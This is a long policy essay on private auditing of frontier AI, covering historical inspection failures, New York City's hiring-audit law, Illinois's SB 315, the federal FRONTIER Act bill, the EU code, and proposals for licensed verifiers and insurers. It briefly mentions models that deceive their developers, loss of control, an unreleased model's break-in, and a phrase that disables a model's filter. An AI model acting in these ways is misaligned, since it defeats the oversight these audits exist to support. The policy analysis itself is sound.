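The most dangerous flaw was in MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Bad sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

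The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Congress kept delegation, and abolishing it would have been hard to justify. Commercial aviation in rich countries has an exceptional safety record, and manufacturers' employees have done much of the certifying throughout. The arrangement failed when the technology was new, the manufacturer was in a hurry and the regulator did not understand what it had delegated.

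### Breast implants

In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk medical device chooses and pays a "notified body", a private firm that a national authority has approved to check such devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which reviewed the design documents for PIP's breast implants and inspected its quality system, the procedures PIP used to control production. This work was more like certifying an AI company under ISO/IEC 42001 than testing a model.

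PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It never had an implant tested or looked at PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved gel. PIP's founder later told police that staff hid the evidence before visits. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, inspectors from the French medicines regulator went to the factory and found the unapproved gel. By then some 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

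A court convicted PIP's founder of fraud, but the company had gone bankrupt and couldn't compensate anyone, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might break the rules. Whether patients could get damages depended on national law. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim that year, though in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, so its liability for the same inspections could differ between France and Germany.

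A new EU regulation, which took effect for medical devices in 2021, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. European experts now join national authorities in assessing the notified bodies. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body.

### What separated better results from worse ones

Five conditions help explain why private inspection worked better for kettles than private auditing did for Enron. The ratings below are judgments. The cases cannot show how much each condition matters, because there are few of them and they are best known for their failures.

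| Condition | Accounts | Electrical products | Aircraft | Implants | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable, measurable standard | Mostly | Yes | Mostly, but not for new features | Yes, but the inspector didn't measure the gel | Only for some narrow skills |
| Frequent, visible failures | Partly | Yes | Visible but rare | No, hidden for years | Only for everyday errors |
| Buyers who bear the risk | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Patients did, but relied on surgeons | Partly |
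| Rechecking by a public body | Weak before 2002, yearly since | Yearly audits of laboratories | Too weak for MCAS | Too late | Not routine |
| Liability for bad inspections | Yes | Some | Mainly on the manufacturer | Depends on the country | Unsettled |

Frontier AI is furthest from the first condition. Some tests have clear results, such as whether a model can break into a particular practice network, but there is no similarly clear measure of whether a model would try to escape its developer's control. There is also no common pass mark, because each company that signed the White House accord will write its own minimum standards. The leading developers' models change every couple of months, while accounting rules change over years. This pace is a concern because even the mature inspection system for aircraft missed a dangerous new feature of the 737 MAX.

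Everyday failures are common and can be noticed quickly, as when a bank's agent refunds the wrong fees. More serious failures can stay hidden, as the ruptured implants did. Nobody noticed Anthropic's January break-in until the company searched its records in July. But an industry can improve even when failures are rare if it learns from each one. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers must report serious incidents as well as crashes, so investigators often find a fault before it kills anyone. AI developers are only beginning to share such reports.

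Buyers bear some of the risk of an AI model, but not the harm done when a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. That makes the last two conditions more important for AI than for toasters, and neither is in place. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some frontier models themselves, but no public body routinely reinspects private evaluators' work as the PCAOB reinspects audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. An injured outsider would also still have great difficulty holding a careless AI evaluator liable for damages.

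### Whether the regulators failed too

Defenders of private testing can reply that all these failures happened under regulation. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* describes a Senate inquiry into why both private watchdogs and government agencies, including the SEC, had missed Enron's wrongdoing. The SEC had not fully reviewed any of Enron's annual reports filed after 1997. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft might crash about 15 more times over the fleet's lifetime, but let it keep flying. French and German authorities supervised PIP and TÜV Rheinland throughout the fraud. Some early warnings about Enron came from the private sector, including from investors who stood to profit if its shares fell.

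Passing a law does not guarantee good supervision. A supervisor without enough skill, money or independence can make things worse, because its approval reassures people who might otherwise have been more careful. Weil argues that a government able to police private verifiers properly would have much less reason to use them, but this overlooks the savings from sampling. The PCAOB inspected 256 of the four largest firms' audits in 2025, a small fraction of the total, and the engineers in Gujarat remeasured only one reading in five. An AI supervisor would save less this way because there are only a handful of frontier developers. It could recheck a sample of the tests within each audit, but it would still need people who understood every developer's models.

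The objection doesn't show that private inspectors would have done better on their own. Without supervision, Andersen would still have wanted to keep Enron as a client, Boeing would still have been in a hurry, and TÜV Rheinland would still have lacked curiosity. It also took public authorities to ground the 737 MAX and stop the sale of PIP's implants, even if they acted late.

The best evidence for unsupervised private inspection is UL's early history. UL tested electrical products for decades before OSHA existed, and in the early 1920s it also certified aircraft, which needed a UL certificate to get insurance. But the insurers behind UL lost money whenever an insured building burned, regardless of who had bought the faulty wire, and cities made private electrical standards legally binding by adopting them in their building codes.

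## Laws that require or license private AI audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to commission audits of software that screens job applicants. It gave private AI audits the kind of legal force that building codes gave private electrical standards. The law is not about frontier models, but it was the first to make private AI audits compulsory, so it has the longest record of any such law.

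### New York City's hiring law

The law covers software that scores, ranks or recommends applicants and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city has enforced these requirements since July 2023.

The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, but the published ratio is then useful evidence for any rejected woman who sues.

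Employers and auditors have a good deal of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also leave out some historical data, as long as it discloses the choice. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied over a year, and the tool advanced 400 of the men and 300 of the women. In the first quarter, when 250 of each applied, it advanced 130 men and only 50 women. Without that quarter, the tool advanced 36% of men and 33% of women, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.93. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data among the problems they met while studying audits done under the law. (Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software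 for such audits.)

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked whether 391 employers complied, searching as a job seeker would. Eighteen employers, just under 5%, had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice about their tool. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because most hiring tools are fair, but employers with bad results may also have found reasons not to publish.

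The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the score and an interview equally isn't covered, even if the interviews rarely change the outcome. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone. So when an employer's website shows no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer uses no AI, uses a tool the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the law was too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

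The city's enforcement agency had the same trouble. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one. The agency did worst when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. It also did little to look for violations on its own initiative, so it depended on complaints, and rejected applicants who don't know that software screened them won't know to file one. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,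 NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The law failed mostly because nobody could tell which employers had to hire an auditor, a problem that competent and honest auditors would not have fixed.

### Illinois

Frontier developers are much easier to identify because there are only a handful and their models are well known. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

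Most of the Illinois act follows California's SB 53 of 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which is a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to be audited. Illinois added the annual audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no comparable requirement in California's or New York's frontier laws.

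A company must hire an auditor if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This test leaves far less to the company's judgment than New York City's definition does. But a developer that spent $5 billion on a model purely for its own research, and sold nothing, would not have to hire an auditor.

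The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The auditor must then assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main section, which requires it to follow its own framework, among other duties. The act doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, so a developer would still comply if it released a model that fulfilled 60 of 200 requests for help with network intrusion, as long as its framework allowed this.

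The framework may not need to mention those requests at all. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When a criminal uses a model's advice to attack a hospital, a human is directing the attack, so the attack appears to fall outside all three categories.

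The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff, the kind of access Chiodo values most.

Under the Illinois act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and other specialists, sets similar conditions. It adds the condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. The act has no such rule, so an auditor that earned nine times as much from advising a developer as from auditing it might still qualify,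 depending on how a court read "financial interest". The act does require the audit report to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to the redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, but it doesn't require the developer to give them one.

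Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that makes $10 million a day from a new model would earn back the first penalty in less than two and a half hours. If a thorough audit cost more than $3 million, a company that compared only the audit's price with the fine would skip it every year. But the company would also have to explain the missing audit to customers, investors and a hostile press, which may worry it more than the fine.

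### California, Connecticut and Virginia

California began by regulating the auditors. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That version failed, and essays from as late as July 2026 describe SB 813 as a failed bill. In September 2026 the governor signed a version with no liability shield. It directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. (The coalition testified at hearings on the California measures and advised on the Illinois text.) A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting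 AI audits.

These laws organize the supply of audits but do not require any developer to buy one. Removing the liability shield benefited bystanders. Under the earlier version, if a patient hurt in an attack on a hospital had sued the developer, the developer could have defended itself with a certificate from a firm it had picked.

Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organizations. Weil explains that a certificate from one of them would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability. This gives developers a reason to volunteer for inspection, which California's laws do not. It also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to developers, because a certificate would save them money in lawsuits as well as reassure customers.

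Virginia's HB 797 only directed a legislative commission to study and recommend how the state should license AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could override much of this by passing the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925. The bill's text is dated July 22, 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

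The bill has two tiers of audited developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. (A developer that sells nothing would escape both tiers, as it would in Illinois.)

The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Its terms mostly match Illinois's but improve on them in some ways. The auditor could also demand access to "personnel" and "systems", and the Commerce Department would receive an unredacted copy of whatever the developer published with redactions. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day, or up to $365 million for a developer that ignored the audit duty for a year.

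Very large developers would need this audit and would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework was adequate, not just whether the company obeyed it. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Careful testing can inform that judgment but can't settle it. The department would have some control by setting minimum requirements for assessments and approving each IVO's methods in advance.

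Under the bill, an IVO that found the phrase that switches off a model's filter would include it in its regular report, due at least every six months, or report it within seven days if it overturned an earlier favorable finding. The report would go to the department and the developer at the same time, so no manager could withhold it. After an out-of-cycle report, the developer would have seven days to say what it would do, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. If the IVO believed the danger was both catastrophic and imminent, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available, so unlike the Illinois act, it could cover advice to a human attacker if the possible damage was large enough.

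The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could take effect without warning if the danger left no time for one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. This power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to need an audit.

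Private contracts lack these powers, but the powers come with two restrictions. No federal official, including the President, could use any other route to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. States would also lose the power to impose their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would probably end Illinois's audits. They could still enforce general consumer-protection law and set conditions for what their own agencies buy.

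### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it that year. For models that might pose systemic risks, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess the model in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They may also skip it if they searched early enough, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

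Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* supports the code's provisions on independent assessment but describes the assessors' funding as "brittle and unsustainable", because many are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess. A think tank called interface wants the EU's AI Office and member governments to use competitions and grants to increase the number of assessors. Without more of them, a developer could honestly report that it had looked for an assessor and found none.

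### Who picks, pays, reads and checks

| Law or code | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Employer or its software supplier | Employer or supplier | Public sees a summary | Nobody routinely |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | Public and state officials see a redacted copy | Nobody routinely |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | Developer | Public sees a redacted copy; Commerce Department gets a full one | Nobody routinely |
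| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | Not stated; presumably the developer | Commerce Department gets the full report directly; public sees a redacted copy | Commerce Department |
| EU code | Developer | Normally the developer | AI Office; public may see a summary | No accreditation, though the AI Office can test models itself |

Under every law in the table, the company being audited chooses its auditor. Connecticut's pilot only narrows the choice, and Weil expects developers to pay the auditors there too. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's frontier law, argues that letting developers choose their assessors would reproduce the usual biases even with conflict-of-interest rules. The Gujarat experiment supports this, because despite strict rules on paper, pollution auditors there passed dirty plants that had hired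 them. None of these laws includes random assignment or payment from a central fund, which, together with rechecks, made the Gujarat auditors more truthful.

The IVO tier of the FRONTIER Act does provide for rechecks. The Commerce Department could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and nothing stops it from giving the job to a different IVO. The department would also have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. An IVO with three or four clients would then lose all of them, so it would have a strong reason not to overlook faults that might come to light.

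Before granting a license, the department would have to find that the applicant was independent of "the artificial intelligence industry" as a whole. Taken literally, this is a hard test for a firm whose only possible clients are AI developers and whose best staff used to work for them, though much would depend on the regulations. IVOs would have to report their funding sources. This would partly address a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, which allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, but a list of donors would not show which shares they owned.

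The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a bigger change, a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. The body would need funding that developers couldn't cut off, such as a compulsory levy. The Illinois act already charges large developers for the cost of administering it, and a similar fee could pay the auditors.

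### Whom the audits protect

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside assessment could protect companies more than people, miss the most important mechanisms of risk, or neglect the harms that affect people most. Each warning applies to part of these laws.

Illinois's law and the federal FRONTIER Act bill do fairly well on mechanisms because both cover models that developers use only internally, like the research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. They differ on what a developer must report within 72 hours. Under the federal bill, a developer must report loss of control of a model whether or not it injures anyone. Under Illinois's law, a developer must report it only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in under a separate Illinois provision on models that deceive their developers,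 but it could have argued that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

The audits don't cover most everyday harm. An attack that killed 40 patients and destroyed $500 million of property would fall below both thresholds. So would a fraud in which a bank's defective AI agent helped take $500 from each of 100,000 people, a total of $50 million. Legislators may have had good reasons for this narrow focus, since other laws already cover fraud and discrimination, and auditors are scarce. But the public would learn almost nothing about such harms from a favorable audit under these laws, and people could easily assume that the audit covered them.

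The warning about protecting companies applies most clearly to the bill's limits on lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe later caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury from "willful misconduct", which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. A patient could not sue an IVO for carelessly trying 20 intrusion requests instead of 200, and a hospital that had lost only money could not sue even over deliberate wrongdoing.

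The immunity addresses the worry that unlimited claims would drive careful audit firms away, and the developer would remain open to lawsuits. But capping damages and requiring insurance would address the same worry while still letting victims claim some compensation from auditors. Because the bill removes the threat of damages for carelessness, it relies on the threat of losing a license to keep auditors careful. That threat depends heavily on the Commerce Department's willingness to revoke the license of one of the few firms able to do the audits.

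### A profession that barely exists

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are none yet for frontier AI safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found the wider field of AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the UK government lists quality, skills and access to information among the field's main problems. An audit law could therefore produce reports that look alike but mean different things, some of them signed by unqualified auditors.

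The laws deal with this shortage differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to retain an IVO would start only a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, that duty, the bill's strongest audit requirement, would never begin, though the annual audits and emergency powers would still apply. The EU code excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. Illinois makes no such exception. From January 2028, every large developer there must find an auditor with "demonstrated competence", and the act leaves unclear who decides whether an auditor has it.

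Supporters can answer that professions grow when there is paid work, since few people will train for a job with no certain customers. Illinois has given the market about 18 months from the signing of the act to develop. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, so those auditors should have at least a year of practice before the first Illinois audits. The code's escape clause may instead hold back the supply of evaluators, because developers who only have to search for one have little reason to help create more.

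California is writing standards first and may require audits later, which lowers the chance that auditing will fill with firms that are good mainly at paperwork. But standards written before anyone has done many audits may be wrong about what auditors need to examine. Illinois will learn sooner, though from audits that may not be very good. How much it learns depends on whether someone compares the reports and checks a sample of them against the developers' records, and the Illinois act assigns no one to do this.

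## Proposals to let licensed verifiers or insurers do the regulator's work

Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has followed the safety plan it wrote. Some scholars would give private firms the much bigger job of working out what a developer must do to be safe and making sure it does. Others would give the job to insurers, because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the damage.

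### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) works through examples, including the danger that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon.

The government first sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Biological attacks are too rare to count in the same way, so the government would instead set a principle, such as "high confidence" that attackers using the latest methods couldn't get real help from the model in making certain toxins.

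Next, the government invites testing firms to apply for licenses. A group of experts judges whether each applicant's methods would achieve the outcome and decides what "high confidence" means in practice. The government also announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed firm. Developers choose among the firms and can switch.

The licensed firm, or private regulator, does much of what a public regulator would do. It can write rules, monitor the developer, build software that tests models automatically and, if the government has authorized it, collect fines. The government checks whether each private regulator is achieving the outcome, for instance by auditing random samples of its work or running test attacks on the systems it oversees. If a private regulator is failing to achieve it, the government can suspend, restrict or revoke its license.

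Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they deliver, because their licenses would set that. Hadfield and Clark think governments are poorly placed to invent new technology, and hope profits would draw investors and engineers into finding better ways to test and control AI. A private regulator could also hold licenses from several countries. If Canada and Japan each licensed a different set of firms, for example, a developer could satisfy both governments by hiring a firm licensed by both. Governments that disagree about AI, such as those of the United States and China, could then keep their own standards without requiring every company to undergo a separate inspection in each country.

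Hadfield and Clark admit that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular type of AI. Frontier AI is close to that situation.

### Private governance

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the licensed private bodies but lets developers decide whether to join. (Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, and announced a move to OpenAI in 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.)

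A developer that joins gets a safe harbor, which protects it from lawsuits over harm that others cause by misusing its model. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital could not sue a certified developer for ordinary carelessness, but it could still sue for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The safe harbor also excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July break-in.

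The private certifier audits each developer once a year and can withdraw the protection. A government commission licenses the certifiers. If it revokes a negligent certifier's license, all of that certifier's clients lose their protection at once. This is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since a careful developer would not want to risk its protection by sharing a certifier with a reckless one.

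Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to control the misuse of a technology with so many uses. When a fraudster makes phone calls, the victims can't sue the phone company. Liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and almost every human act, good or bad, involves intelligence. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards for AI, and a single bad ruling could set the industry back by months.

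The comparison with phone companies supports this argument less than it seems to. A phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. Ball also notes that many industries with this protection, including electricity and telecommunications, are among the most heavily regulated in America. They got their protection alongside compulsory rules, not through a scheme they could decline.

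Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation. In 2025, its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* described a voluntary system in which a certificate from an independent verification organization (IVO) would serve as a "gold standard" seal, and states could add protection from lawsuits as a further incentive. By June 2026, its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argued that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that improves itself, but remain voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. Fathom also wants IVOs to examine the models with their own tools, not just confirm that developers do what they say.

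Some versions offer developers a weaker legal reward than a safe harbor. Under an Ohio bill that Hadfield and Freedman describe, a verified developer gets a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, which means the court assumes the developer was careful unless the victim produces strong enough evidence to the contrary. Victims normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the effect depends on how much evidence the court demands. Ball accepts that a presumption could replace the safe harbor, either entirely or only for the largest harms, for example those above $500 million. But a weaker reward would probably persuade fewer developers to join.

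Private governance might not need a statute at all. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay from February 2026 on Ball's newsletter, Ball suggests that an insurer could agree to cover a developer only if a private body had verified its safety claims. (Ball discloses a small stake in AIUC, the startup that insures AI agents.)

### Who polices the verifiers

All these schemes rely on the government to revoke the licenses of verifiers that are too lenient. Weil objects that a government able to police verifiers properly would have much less reason to use them. If the government lacked that ability, lenient verifiers would have little reason to fear losing their licenses.

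A government would need far fewer experts to check a sample of private verifiers' assessments than to do them all itself. Suppose verifiers make 50 assessments a year, and each takes ten experts two months. The government would need about 83 full-time experts to do all of them, but only about eight to repeat one in ten. The threat of a recheck could still deter verifiers from passing models that should fail. If a verifier wrongly passed five models a year, and a recheck always exposed a false pass, the verifier would have a 41% chance of being caught within a year and a 79% chance within three.

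Hadfield and Clark write that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but they concede that it would still have to recruit technical experts.

The reply assumes that the government's problem is too few staff. The eight experts would need to be able to repeat any assessment they drew, whether it concerned biology, hacking or a model's internal workings. A small number could be enough, but they would have to be about as skilled as the verifiers' own staff.

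It also assumes that a recheck gives a clear answer, which is doubtful for questions such as whether a model would resist its developer's control. If rechecks exposed only half of the false passes, the chance of catching the lenient verifier within a year would fall from 41% to 23%.

Even a perfect recheck would work mainly by deterring verifiers from issuing false passes, because any particular false pass would still have a 90% chance of going unchecked. That risk is tolerable if the worst result is some faulty refunds, since the verifier will probably be caught before the damage grows large. But it would be unacceptable for a model that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misuses it, so the government would want to recheck every such model and would save very little.

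Finally, verifiers must believe the government would revoke a license. If three verifiers served all the frontier developers, closing one would leave its clients with only two alternatives, both already busy. Under Ball's rule, every client would also lose its legal protection on the same day. Ball intends this "blunt instrument" only for serious misconduct, so a verifier that was slightly too lenient might reasonably expect to keep its license.

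The reply is therefore persuasive for AI products that many companies make and whose failures the government can count. It is much weaker for catastrophic risks from a handful of developers, where the government would need most of the expertise anyway. Private verifiers might still be worth using there, because they can pay more and try new methods sooner than the government can.

Outsourcing could also make the government less able to check anything. A 2025 essay in The Dispatch warns that officials who leave the details to private bodies would have less reason to keep in touch with experts and industry, and might eventually lose track of what is happening at the frontier. The experts who recheck the samples could lose track too if they spent most of their time reading other people's reports.

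A rival proposal would replace competing verifiers with a single self-regulatory body under federal supervision. A July 2026 essay in Lawfare recommends a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Google and Demis Hassabis have proposed similar plans. Developers couldn't shop for a lenient verifier if there were only one. But the industry would fund the body, at least in Hassabis's version, and if it became too friendly to developers, no competing verifier could expose it. Only a capable federal supervisor could correct that, so this plan also needs government expertise.

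### What a shield against lawsuits rewards

A developer that can be sued has a reason to look for any precaution that costs less than the lawsuits it would prevent. Weil argues that a liability shield replaces this broad incentive with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the shield.

Suppose a certificate requires a model to refuse 95% of a standard set of requests for help with network intrusion. The developer's engineers then find that the model is much more helpful to intruders who write in a language the test doesn't include. Fixing this would cost $3 million and prevent $16 million of expected harm to outsiders.

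| Legal position (figures invented) | Share of losses that victims recover | What the fix saves the developer | Does a $3 million fix pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | One half | $8 million | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | One quarter | $4 million | Yes, narrowly |
| Full safe harbor | None | Nothing | No |

The exception for gross negligence might change the result in the last row, because the developer knew about the fault and ignored it. But that would give the developer a reason not to let its engineers look for faults outside the test.

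Defenders can answer that certification might still do more good than the lawsuits it displaces. Victims of AI misuse have great difficulty winning in court, so the threat of lawsuits may prevent little harm now, whereas a demanding certificate could force developers to take precautions they would otherwise skip. This argument is reasonable if the certificate really is demanding. But as The Dispatch points out, protection from lawsuits attracts developers only if they want to avoid lawsuits badly enough. If lawsuits are a weak threat, few developers will join, and if they are a strong one, the protection removes an incentive that was already working. Compulsory verification, which Fathom now supports for catastrophic risks, avoids this dilemma because it doesn't rely on developers choosing to join.

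In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the policy writer Anton Leicht supports Ball's general vision but sees limits to it once AI development moves out of a competitive market and into secrecy. For example, a developer working secretly for a government would have little use for a seal that impresses customers.

A shield also leaves victims without compensation. Under the full safe harbor, the hospital would get nothing. Ball points out that only about half of the money from injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% from a federal fund for people injured by vaccines. That is a good argument for a similar fund for AI, but Ball's seven-point outline doesn't include one.

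### Making insurers pay for wrong assessments

Weil would keep developers fully liable and require them to carry insurance against the harm they cause. An insurer would assess each developer, either with its own staff or by hiring an outside evaluator. If it mistook a dangerous developer for a safe one and charged too little, it would have to pay the claims, and if it charged too much, it would lose the developer to another insurer. An evaluator hired by the insurer would also be working for a client that loses money when a report is too flattering.

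Insurance premiums can change what a developer does. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and the insurer charges $14 million to cover its costs and profit. It offers to halve the premium if the developer installs live monitoring that would halve the risk. The monitoring costs $3 million a year and saves $7 million in premiums, so the developer installs it without any law requiring it.

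The insurer can also attach conditions, such as never running unreleased models with internet access. A policy would cover the whole company for a year at a time, so ordinary model updates wouldn't need a new policy. Big changes, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, would require a new assessment.

Insurers would charge secretive developers more. If a developer refused to let evaluators in and the insurer couldn't tell whether the risk was 1% or 4%, the insurer would probably price the policy as if the risk were closer to 4%. Weil calls this surcharge a "tax on opacity". Developers could therefore save money by volunteering information that a regulator would have to demand.

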